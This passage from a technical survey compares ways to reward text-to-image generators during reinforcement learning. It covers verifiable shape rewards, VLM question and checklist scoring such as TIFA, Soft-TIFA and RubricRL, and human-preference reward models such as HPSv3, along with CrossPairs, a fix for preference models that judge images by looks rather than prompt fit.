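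More training on complicated shapes didn't always transfer better. Training on the matched tasks led to a lower GenEval score than training on the easy ones, but a higher score on GenEval 2, whose prompts combine more requirements. This fits the results on shapes, where matched training mainly helped the model satisfy many constraints at once.

Training on flat shapes may also have affected the style of the images. For one DrawBench prompt, the model trained on easy tasks drew a vase as a flat shape without shading. The aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.517 to 5.483, and the human-preference score HPS-v2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.294. Different seeds can't explain the drop in HPS-v2.1, because that test used the same seed for every model. Four other preference scores (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward) rose, and the annotators preferred the trained model overall, so the loss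 of quality seems small.

Pyatkin and colleagues saw a larger drop in quality with text. Training on checkable constraints raised one model's score on a test of such constraints from 81.1% to 92.2%, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggest adding a reward model trained on human preferences to balance the constraints.

Li and colleagues report training results for only one generator, released in 2024, and one algorithm. A newer generator that already places and counts objects well may gain much less. The code can detect only eight colours and three flat shapes on a plain background, so it can't directly reward depth, texture or the direction an animal faces. Any improvement in these would have to transfer from what the code does reward.

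### Mixing shapes with other rewards

In the mixtures, the VVR code scores only the images of shapes, and each of the other rewards scores only the images for its own prompts. The total number of training prompts stays the same, so adding VVR to one other reward halves the number of prompts for that reward.

Even so, adding easy VVR tasks to the GenEval 2 training slightly raised the GenEval 2 score, from 0.454 to 0.478. That test has only 80 prompts, so the gain could be due to chance. The model trained on the mixture also drew the vase with shading again. On the same 160 prompts, people preferred its images 58.6% of the time (interval 53% to 65%) over those from the model trained on GenEval 2 alone.

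Adding VVR lowered some scores. Text accuracy fell from 0.962 to 0.941 in the text mixture and from 0.856 to 0.826 in the five-reward mixture. PickScore, a human-preference score and one of the five rewards, also fell slightly in the latter, from 0.850 to 0.848. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to the smaller number of prompts for each original reward, but they didn't test a longer run that restored those prompts.

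### Comparing an image with a known target

VVR accepts any image that satisfies the prompt, while other rewards compare the output with one specific picture. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) trains a model to write code that redraws a given image. One part of the reward measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the drawing and the original.

*GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to graphic design. Each training example is a finished design with a file listing its text, colours and layout. The reward compares the generated image with both, checking whether the text is correct, whether the colours are close to those in the file, whether the number of text and image elements matches, and how similar the image looks to the original design. It also includes two general quality scores that don't use the original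 design or its file. The final reward is a weighted average of these scores.

This reward trains a language model that turns the design file into a prompt, while the image generator stays fixed. For each design, the language model writes several prompts, the generator draws an image from each, and GRPO reinforces the prompts whose images score best. By contrast, *PosterReward* (2026) has no target picture and uses a trained scorer's output to train the image generator itself.

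The average reward on 100 test designs rose from 0.398 to 0.559 with the generator FLUX.1-dev, and from 0.560 to 0.647 with the newer FLUX.2-dev. The highest possible score is 0.758. With FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy improved from 0.446 to 0.643. All these figures come from the measures used in the training reward.

Two of the three measures of similarity to the target picture fell slightly with both generators. Deganutti and colleagues point out that many different images can satisfy the same design brief. Even with a target, the reward still relies on trained networks, using a detector to count the elements and a text reader to check the words.

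In a separate test, Deganutti and colleagues had a VLM describe each design's purpose, message and audience, and compared the description with the original brief. The test's main score rose only from 52.5 to 52.7 with FLUX.1-dev, and fell from 65.0 to 61.6 with FLUX.2-dev. The designs followed their specifications more closely, but they didn't communicate their purpose any better.

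## Instruction following scored by questions and checklists

Ordinary code can check whether an image matches a prompt about coloured shapes, but not a prompt such as "two crows on a red bench in the snow". That prompt has five requirements: there is a bench, the bench is red, there are two crows, the crows are on the bench, and there is snow. Instruction following is the share of a prompt's requirements that an image meets, so an image with three crows and everything else right scores four out of five.

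Other metrics, such as CLIPScore, measure the overall similarity between an image and its prompt instead of checking each requirement separately. CLIPScore uses CLIP to convert the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. If the prompt asks for black crows on a red bench, an image of red crows on a black bench can get a similar score because it contains nearly the same objects and colors.

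*NegT2IBench* compared both kinds of scorer with human judgments of every requirement in 600 generated images. It measured agreement on which images are better on a scale from −100 to 100. Six similarity and preference scores reached at most 28, while the best VLM reached 63 when asked about each requirement separately. Many of the prompts contained negations, which similarity scores handle especially badly, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary prompts.

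### One question about the whole prompt

The simplest way to use a VLM is to ask whether the image shows the prompt. VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the probability that the VLM's answer is "yes":

$$s = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{image},\ \text{"Does this image show \{prompt\}?"})$$

The probability is a graded score, so two flawed images rarely tie. The method needs only one question per image and doesn't require breaking the prompt into parts. But the VLM has to assess every requirement in a single answer, and a low score doesn't show which requirements failed.

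VLMs agree better with people when they answer a separate question about each requirement. In *NegT2IBench*, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B had to decide whether each image was completely correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with people, it scored 48 with one question about the whole prompt and 70 with separate questions. A version with four times as many parameters also scored 48 with the single question.

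### One question for each requirement

TIFA (2023) has a language model write questions and expected answers based on the prompt. A VLM then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

Some questions only make sense if the answer to another is "yes". If the image has no bench, a VLM asked "is the bench red?" might say "yes" because something else is red. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, also from 2023, links each question to the ones that must be answered "yes" first. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure as a training reward. When a question fails, every question that depends on it also counts as failed, without the VLM having to answer it.

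This heavily penalises leaving out an object. Suppose the generator draws two crows standing in the snow but no bench. The image fails the questions about the bench, its colour and the crows' position, so it scores 2/5. An image whose only error is a green bench loses just one mark.

Kamath and colleagues combined separate questions with graded answers in Soft-TIFA, the scoring method for GenEval 2. Fixed templates produce both the prompts and the questions, so no requirement is left out. If $p_i$ is the probability that the VLM gives the correct answer to question $i$, the score is one of two averages:

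$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \Big(\prod_i p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

One test measured how often each method scored a completely correct image above one with a mistake. With the same VLM, the geometric mean did so 94.5% of the time, the arithmetic mean 93.0%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. The test slightly favours the geometric mean, because annotators counted an image as correct only if it met every requirement. It also compares images from different prompts, whereas GRPO needs a scorer that can distinguish between images from the same prompt.

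Scoring with separate questions may also stay accurate for longer as newer generators are released. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three VLMs released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each VLM agreed less with people on images from generators released after it. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA.

### Four requirements out of five

If the VLM marks each requirement 0 or 1, the image with three crows gets 0.8 under the ordinary mean. It gets 0 under both all-or-nothing scoring and the geometric mean, because one zero makes the product zero. The geometric mean is more useful when the VLM outputs probabilities. The table assumes that it gives 0.95 to every met requirement and 0.1 to every unmet one.

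| Image | Mean | Geometric mean | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five met | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Three crows | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Three crows on a green bench | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Only the snow is right | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0 |

Averaging the scores gives every requirement equal weight, so the generator can make up for a wrong count by getting the colour right. It will probably learn the easy requirements first. In a long prompt with twenty requirements, a missing crow lowers the reward by only a twentieth of the maximum.

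All-or-nothing scoring doesn't allow such trade-offs, but with complicated prompts a group often contains no completely correct image to reinforce. On GenEval 2, the best generator met 85% of individual requirements by human judgment but met every requirement in only 36% of prompts.

The geometric mean rewards the generator most for fixing its worst failure. If the probability for the crow count rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the geometric mean rises by 0.09 and the ordinary mean by only 0.02. The geometric mean is also more sensitive to the VLM's mistakes. If the VLM overlooks the snow in a perfect image and scores the snow 0.02, the geometric mean falls from 0.95 to 0.44, while the ordinary mean falls to 0.76.

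The choice between the mean and all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always affect training. Suppose one image in a group of four is perfect and the other three each fail one of five requirements. With 0-or-1 marks, the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 under the mean, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. The rules can lead to different training when no image is perfect or when the imperfect images fail different numbers of requirements.

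### RubricRL: a new checklist for every prompt

Most users' prompts don't come from templates, so each one needs questions written for it. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write them. The model reads the prompt several times, with the aspects to consider in a different order each time, and proposes about ten criteria per reading. These can cover counts, colours, written text, positions, realism and style. The model then picks the ten most important.

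During training, o4-mini marks each image 1 or 0 on each of ten criteria, and the reward is the average mark. The abstract describes a weighting that adapts to the prompt, but the reward formula weights all ten criteria equally, and only the choice of criteria adapts. *Lens* (2026) uses a similar reward, with GPT-4.1-mini marking each criterion 1 or 0.

Feng and colleagues used the same training method and settings to train four generators on this reward and on six others, including CLIPScore and several preference models. The table shows scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark with long, detailed prompts. "Best other" is the highest score from training on any of the six other rewards.

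| Generator | GenEval: original | Best other | RubricRL | DPG-Bench: original | Best other | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8B) | 76.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 52.4 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 85.4 | 90.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

RubricRL had the highest overall score every time, leading by 3 to 6 points on GenEval but only about 1 point or less on DPG-Bench. A detector scores GenEval, so the lead there is useful evidence that the generators weren't just learning to make images that o4-mini scores highly, though the detector has its own problems with newer generators. Users who compared images from the differently trained models also chose RubricRL's most often.

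Training also did better than selecting images with the same checklist. Feng and colleagues generated eight images per prompt with the original Phi3 model and kept the four that scored highest on the checklist. This raised the GenEval score to 79.3, against 84.7 after training. Ordinary best-of-N keeps only the top image and might have come closer to the trained model's score.

### AutoRubric-T2I: one checklist for all prompts

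Kao and colleagues learn a single list of weighted rules from human preferences and use it for every prompt. The rules have to be general, but the VLM sees the prompt as well as the image when it applies them. The method, AutoRubric-T2I, learns the list as follows:

1. Select 256 preference pairs. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules.
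2. For every rule and every image, have a VLM judge estimate the probability that the image satisfies the rule.
3. Fit a weight to each rule so that the weighted total predicts which image people chose. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those of redundant rules to zero. Keep the 20 rules with the largest positive weights.
4. Find pairs where the list still picks the wrong image, and have Gemini write new rules that would explain people's choices. Repeat for ten rounds.

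The third step is a logistic regression. If $p_j(y)$ is the probability that image $y$ satisfies rule $j$, and $w_j$ is that rule's weight, the model predicts that people prefer image $a$ to image $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big(p_j(a) - p_j(b)\big)\Big)$$

The reward for a single image is $\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y)$. Kao and colleagues found that allowing negative weights gave worse results. Negative weights also make the list hard to interpret, because satisfying a rule would lower the reward.

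The rules help because a VLM that scores images one at a time often can't tell which is better. On 1,000 image pairs ranked by experts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored the preferred image higher in only 26.5% of pairs. The reported figures imply that it gave both images the same score in about 63% of pairs. With the learned rules, it picked the preferred image 62.5% of the time, slightly more often than when it compared the two images side by side (59.4%). With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the rules added almost nothing to side-by-side comparison (71.4% against 70.8%).

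Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. The table shows results on two instruction-following benchmarks, each with short and long prompts. HPSv3 is a reward model trained on a large set of human preferences, and both rule-based rewards were learned from pairs in the same set. AutoRule, an earlier method developed for text, weights all its rules equally.

| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
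|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Explicit rules did better than HPSv3 on all four tests, but AutoRule achieved much of that gain without learned weights. AutoRubric-T2I beat AutoRule by 2.5 points on one test and by less than a point on the other three. In a separate comparison, 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked AutoRubric-T2I's image 44.8% of the time (chance is 25%).

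AutoRubric-T2I depends on more human data than its 256 pairs, because an existing reward model helps select them. It isn't clear whether a general list of criteria works better than a new one for each prompt, since Kao and colleagues did not train a generator on RubricRL's reward for comparison. RubricRL can include a criterion specifically for the red bench, while AutoRubric-T2I has to cover the bench with a rule that also works for every other prompt. However, AutoRubric-T2I's criteria and weights reflect what people preferred.

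### Judges that answer "yes" too easily

VLMs sometimes report things that aren't in the image. This harms training when the VLM judge answers "yes" for both a correct image and an incorrect one, because the reward then doesn't distinguish between them.

The size of this bias toward "yes" is hard to determine. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Soft-TIFA gave the weakest generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, an average score of 40.8% per requirement, while annotators accepted only 33.7%. For the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Soft-TIFA was slightly too strict, giving 82.8% where annotators accepted 84.4%. Middling probabilities in uncertain cases could explain both errors without any general preference for "yes". In *NegT2IBench*, annotators found a mistake in about 18% of the images that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted as completely correct, but the model also rejected 22% of the correct images.

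Feng and colleagues found that o4-mini both overcounted and undercounted objects, mostly in poor images with tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. This may be why training with RubricRL raised the Phi3 generator's counting score from 46% to 61% but slightly lowered the score of the much weaker Qwen2.5 generator.

Overall, o4-mini agreed with people on 94.8% of criteria. Each image gets ten marks, so if the errors were independent, about 41% of images would have at least one wrong mark. Each wrong mark changes the reward by 0.1, the same as the difference between meeting nine criteria and meeting all ten.

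### Wrong and missing criteria

Language models rarely write criteria that contradict the prompt. Ten annotators checked 1,000 of RubricRL's criteria and found that 98.1% were consistent with the prompt and 0.95% contained an invented requirement. The check didn't measure how many of the prompt's requirements the criteria left out.

A limit of ten criteria must leave some out when prompts are long. Ban and colleagues set no limit. For about 10,000 prompts from real users, their language model wrote an average of 18 questions per prompt and a maximum of 70.

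A list can also cover the whole prompt and still miss what makes the image good. Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on their questions alone, and two AI judges preferred the trained model's images to the original model's only 37% of the time. The trained model's images had lost detail, and some lacked the requested style or scenery. RubricRL's checklists may avoid some of this damage because they also assess realism and aesthetics, while Ban and colleagues' questions cover only what the prompt mentions or implies.

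Questions about what should be present can also encourage clutter. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on the questions and a preference score added a solid wooden horse to the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that extra objects like this make the requested items easier to recognise. They therefore added a second list of questions about unwanted content, which they use only when the prompt requires strict adherence. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail.

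### Negated requests

Prompts can also say what to leave out, as in "a non-wooden bench" or "no cat", but generators are bad at following such instructions. In *NegT2IBench*, they drew an object in a requested colour 85% of the time but avoided a forbidden colour only 31% of the time. Across all categories, 41.5% of the failed requirements involved an image showing what the prompt had ruled out.

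A reward could help image models follow prompts that contain a negation, but the wording of the judge's question matters. For "a non-wooden bench", the judge can be asked "is the bench wooden?" (correct answer "no") or "is the bench non-wooden?" (correct answer "yes"). All eight VLMs in the benchmark agreed less with people when the question contained the negation. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 70 to 54, where 100 is perfect agreement, and its larger version's fell from 74 to 67. It is safer to ask whether the image has the forbidden property and reward the answer "no".

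Ban and colleagues phrase their questions about unwanted content the other way round, so that "yes" always means the image complies. For example, they ask whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. This may be the harder form for a VLM, although their judge is newer than those in the benchmark.

*NegT2IBench* covers forbidden properties and positions but not forbidden objects, so it doesn't measure how well judges handle prompts such as "no cat". The equivalent solution for forbidden objects is to ask "Is there a cat?" and reward the answer "no".

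Negated requests also create two problems that better wording can't fix. First, a generator can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench, so the reward has to check that there is a bench before checking its material. Second, some requests are too easy. Almost any picture of a cup satisfies "a cup that is not flying", so every image in the group passes and the requirement gives GRPO no training signal.

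### The cost of many questions

*NegT2IBench* measured 0.49 seconds per image for Qwen3-VL-8B on one GPU, with an average of 4.66 questions per image. At that rate, 18 questions would take about 1.9 seconds. The benchmark's detector-based checker took 0.78 seconds and runs the detector only once per image, regardless of the number of requirements.

AutoRubric-T2I requires 20 passes through the VLM for every image. Kao and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20 times as much computation as a VLM reward model that scores the image in one pass. For 10,000 prompts with four images each, that is 800,000 passes. Running many of them in parallel saves time but not computation. Ban and colleagues reduce the computation by putting several questions into one request and skipping any that depend on a failed question.

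### Choosing how hard the prompts are

Even an accurate checklist teaches little if the generator meets every requirement, or almost none. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, developed a method called CompGen that controls the difficulty of the training prompts. It starts from a scene graph, a diagram of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. With $O$ objects, $A$ attributes and $R$ relations, the difficulty is

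$$D = O \cdot \max\Big(1, \frac{A}{O}\Big) \cdot \max\Big(1, \frac{R}{O}\Big)$$

One example describes an apple and a brown dog to the right of a tiny white cat. It has three objects, three attributes and one relation, so its difficulty is 3, the largest of those counts. With six attributes, its difficulty would be 6. The formula is crude, since an apple, a dog and a cat with no attributes or relations would also score 3.

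To reach a target difficulty, a program starts with a small graph and repeatedly adds or removes an attribute or relation. It always keeps changes that move the graph closer to the target, and occasionally keeps others so that it doesn't get stuck. A language model turns the finished graph into a prompt, and a program writes the questions from the same graph, so the questions cover every requirement. The reward is the average probability of a "yes" answer.

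Training with CompGen raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average on five benchmarks from 54.9% to 66.6%. Training with the same VLM but a single question about the whole prompt raised it to 61.4%, though some of the difference may come from the curriculum rather than the questions. The choice of VLM mattered about as much. With the weakest of the four tested, CompGen's average was 57.2%.

The order of the prompts had a smaller effect. The original model scored 42% on GenEval. Training on prompts in random order raised this to 52.1% at best, moving steadily from easy to hard prompts raised it to 53.8%, and gradually shifting the mix towards harder prompts raised it to 54.6%. Wang and colleagues also report that training mostly on easy prompts or mostly on hard ones generalised poorly.

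## Reward models trained on human preferences

A checklist covers only what someone has written down. A person who asks for "two crows on a red bench in the snow" also wants convincing feathers and a bench that looks solid, but prompts rarely mention such details. A preference reward model is a network that learns these qualities from many human choices between two images for the same prompt. It gives each new image a score, and the scores predict which of two images a person would choose.

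People's preference for an image depends on both how well it matches the prompt and how good it looks, so it differs from either measure alone. If a prompt asks for two crows, many people would pick a beautiful picture of three over a murky picture of two, but a gorgeous picture of a lighthouse should lose to both. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) told annotators to consider both the match with the prompt and the quality of the image. Their first rule for conflicts ranks a clearly better-looking image higher, even if the other fits the prompt better.

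The main argument for preference rewards is that prompts leave out so much. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak et al., 2023) points out that users may start with an incomplete idea and write a prompt that lacks details. A checklist based on that prompt can't recover the missing details, but users' choices between images carry some information about them. The paper compared its preference model, PickScore, with CLIP, which measures an image's similarity to the prompt. When each selected the best image from a set of candidates, people preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's 71.3% of the time.

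### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most preference rewards use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two images $a$ and $b$ for the prompt $c$ have scores $r(a,c)$ and $r(b,c)$, the probability that a person chooses $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a,c) - r(b,c)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a,c) - r(b,c))}}$$

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of 0.1 raises it to 52.5%, a lead of 1 to 73% and a lead of 3 to 95%. SpatialScore and AutoRubric-T2I use the same formula.

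Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the human choice. If the chosen image scores 1 higher than the rejected one, this loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the rejected image scores 1 higher, the loss is about 1.31, and the update moves the two scores towards the order people chose.

The formula depends only on the difference between two images' scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models aren't comparable. The formula also assumes that an image has the same score no matter which image it is compared with. This allows a model to score one image at a time, as GRPO usually requires, but the model can't represent circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

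### From ImageReward to HPSv3

Three preference models from 2023 are still in wide use. To train the earliest, ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts from real users. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs, and the full dataset contained about 137,000 pairs. The model overfitted quickly, so the researchers kept part of the underlying network fixed.

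Kirstain and colleagues collected choices through a web application. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie, and the application replaced the rejected image with a new one. The users wanted the images for themselves, so they knew what they had meant by the prompt. Wu and colleagues hired annotators for HPSv2, but used a wider range of images, drawn from nine generators and real photographs. They also had ChatGPT clean up the prompts, because about 15% of the prompts in their main source named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski.

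*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added high-quality photographs and images from newer generators, and replaced CLIP with a much larger VLM. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trained UnifiedReward, a VLM that outputs, as text, either a rating of one image or a choice of the better of two. The last two columns of the table show how often each model ranked a pair of images the way people did.

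| Reward model | Human judgments collected | Underlying network | ImageReward's test | HPSv3's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 pairs | BLIP | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 pairs | CLIP | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 pairs | CLIP | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| UnifiedReward (2025) | 236,000 examples, including video | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60.0% | – |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 76.9% |

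HPSv3 leads by a wide margin on its own test set but beats HPSv2 by only about a point on ImageReward's test set. Much of its lead comes from the larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP in the same way, it reached 63.5% on the HPSv3 test, and a 2-billion-parameter VLM reached 66.3%. To account for uncertain labels, HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, but this raised its accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

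UnifiedReward scores lower in the table partly because it can rate a single image only in whole numbers, so it often can't separate two similar ones. Only about 69,000 of its training examples concern generated images, and most of the rest are about video or about answering questions on images and videos. On a different set of image pairs, the full model was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a version trained for the same number of steps on only the generated images. Training a model to understand images therefore seems to help it judge them.

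Preference datasets are still growing. Ban and colleagues trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard, where users compared images from more than 100 generators up to June 2026. They randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise, to make the score depend less on these surface properties. They note that the model still doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt.

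### How often people agree

A preference model can only be as consistent as the choices it is trained on. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65.3% of image pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement for HPSv2. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPSv3's data but only 59.9% for HPSv2's, so they evidently measured agreement differently from Wu and colleagues.

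A model can predict people's preferences better than an individual person can, even if it detects nothing in the images that people miss. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A to image B. Two people chosen at random agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, but a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. On its own test, HPSv2 matched people's choices 83.3% of the time. This is more often than one annotator matched another, but slightly less often than one annotator matched the average ranking (85.0%).

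PickScore also predicted users' choices more accurately than human judges did (70.5% against 68.0%). Random guessing scored 56.8%, because ties earned half a point. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the users had in mind.

How often annotators agree depends heavily on how different the images are. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65.2% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images in a GRPO group all come from the same generator, so agreement about them is probably closer to the lower figure. Accuracy on a test set with many pairs of clearly unequal quality will therefore overstate how well a reward model can rank a group. HPSv3's training data has a related weakness. Except for one part that came from Midjourney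 users, Ma and colleagues kept only pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, which removes bad labels but also removes pairs that are hard to judge.

Some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and tests it on that user's other choices. A single reward for everyone can only represent something like the average taste.

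### Testing the reader instead of the taste

These accuracy figures don't show whether a reward model can tell what is in the image. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by holding the image fixed and changing the prompt. For example, the model should give a photo of a mug to the left of a plate a higher score with the prompt "a mug to the left of a plate" than with "a mug to the right of a plate". Because the image is the same, its beauty can't affect the result.

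They built such pairs from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground uses captions that arrange the same things differently, WhatsUp tests positions, and CVBench has separate parts for spatial relations and counting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table also shows accuracy on ImageReward's preference test and the average over all eight visual tests. The last row is an ordinary VLM with no preference training. Su and colleagues used its probability of answering "Yes" as the score, much as VQAScore does.

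| Model | Preference | Winoground | WhatsUp | Relations | Counting | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

The three older models are close to chance on position, composition and this counting test, so a generator trained on one of them gets almost no guidance on whether the mug is on the correct side. The models can still detect some errors in content. ImageReward was right 96% of the time when the wrong caption mentioned something extra, and HPSv2 scored 80% on an easier counting test.

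HPSv3 does better on most of these tests, but worse than the plain VLM. Its preference accuracy is 10.2 points higher than the VLM's, but it scores 16.6 points lower on Winoground and 11.0 lower on WhatsUp. Su and colleagues attribute these losses to the preference training. However, they say HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas Ma and colleagues say they used the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so the gap may include differences between the two base models.

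Su and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment, in which they trained a smaller VLM, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's preference pairs. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its visual average fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The visual average of SmolVLM2, a VLM from a different family, also fell by about 7 points.

### Why looks are enough

Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the reward into two parts:

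$$r(x,c) = b(x) + a(x,c)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the average score of image $x$ over all prompts, so it can only reflect general properties such as sharpness. The remainder, $a(x,c)$, depends on how well the image fits the prompt $c$. For an ordinary preference pair, with chosen image $x_w$ and rejected image $x_l$, the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference

$$\big[b(x_w) - b(x_l)\big] + \big[a(x_w,c) - a(x_l,c)\big]$$

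Suppose the chosen image has two crows and crisp feathers, and the rejected one has three crows and blurry feathers. The model can reduce its loss by learning to count crows or by learning to score crisp images higher. If it raises $b$ by 1 for crisp images, it gives the chosen image a 73% probability without using the prompt.

How well a model can predict human preferences from the image alone depends on the dataset. Wu and colleagues tested an aesthetic predictor that takes only the image as input, and it matched human choices on 76.8% of HPSv2's test pairs, more than ImageReward did. On Pick-a-Pic, however, a similar predictor did no better than chance.

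The shortcut can carry over to a trained generator. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a generator trained on HPSv3 was given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background and produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

### Why gentler training did not help

If preference training overwrites a VLM's existing knowledge, changing fewer of its weights might preserve more of it. Su and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and also tried training only the last four layers instead of the last nine. Both methods kept slightly more visual understanding, though still far less than the original VLM had, and both reduced preference accuracy. Stopping training earlier didn't help either, because early checkpoints had even worse visual understanding than later ones, so ordinary overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

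They also merged the original and trained models by averaging their weights:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}$$

Preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$, that is, without merging. Visual understanding fell below a linear interpolation between the two models' scores and was especially poor at small $\lambda$. Merging often works when both sets of weights lie in the same low-loss region for a task. But here that region is for the preference task, which doesn't guarantee that the merged weights will also perform well on visual understanding.

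A third attempt kept the VLM's "Yes" probability as the score and trained it directly. This preserved most of the model's visual understanding, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with a separate scoring layer. Su and colleagues concluded that they needed different data.

### CrossPairs

Their solution, CrossPairs, uses the format of the visual tests for training. Each pair has one image $x$, a correct caption $c_w$ and an incorrect caption $c_l$. The difference in score is

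$$r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l) = a(x,c_w) - a(x,c_l)$$

The $b(x)$ terms cancel, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning which caption fits. The pairs need no new images or human labels. A program takes captions from existing datasets and swaps the colours of two objects, reverses "left" and "right", or changes a count by one. Su and colleagues trained on a mix of about 37,000 of these pairs and 120,000 of ImageReward's preference pairs, using the same loss for both.

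| Qwen3-2B | Preference | Winoground | WhatsUp | Relations | Counting | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 78.4 |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 85.3 |

CrossPairs restored the visual average without reducing preference accuracy, although the score for relations fell further. The pairing itself seems to matter, because when Su and colleagues used the same datasets for ordinary question answering alongside the preference training, the visual average reached only 82.2% and preference accuracy was about a point lower.

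These visual tests have the same format as the training pairs, which could inflate the results. A fairer test uses two images generated from the same prompt, with human labels for which one follows the prompt better. On this test, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% overall, and from 66.1% to 75.0% for counting.

The model also led to better images on GenEval than other reward models did, with an average lead over them of 4.0% in best-of-N selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. Its lead over the best competitor in best-of-50 was about 2 points with each of two generators (64.5% against 62.4%, and 78.1% against 75.7%).

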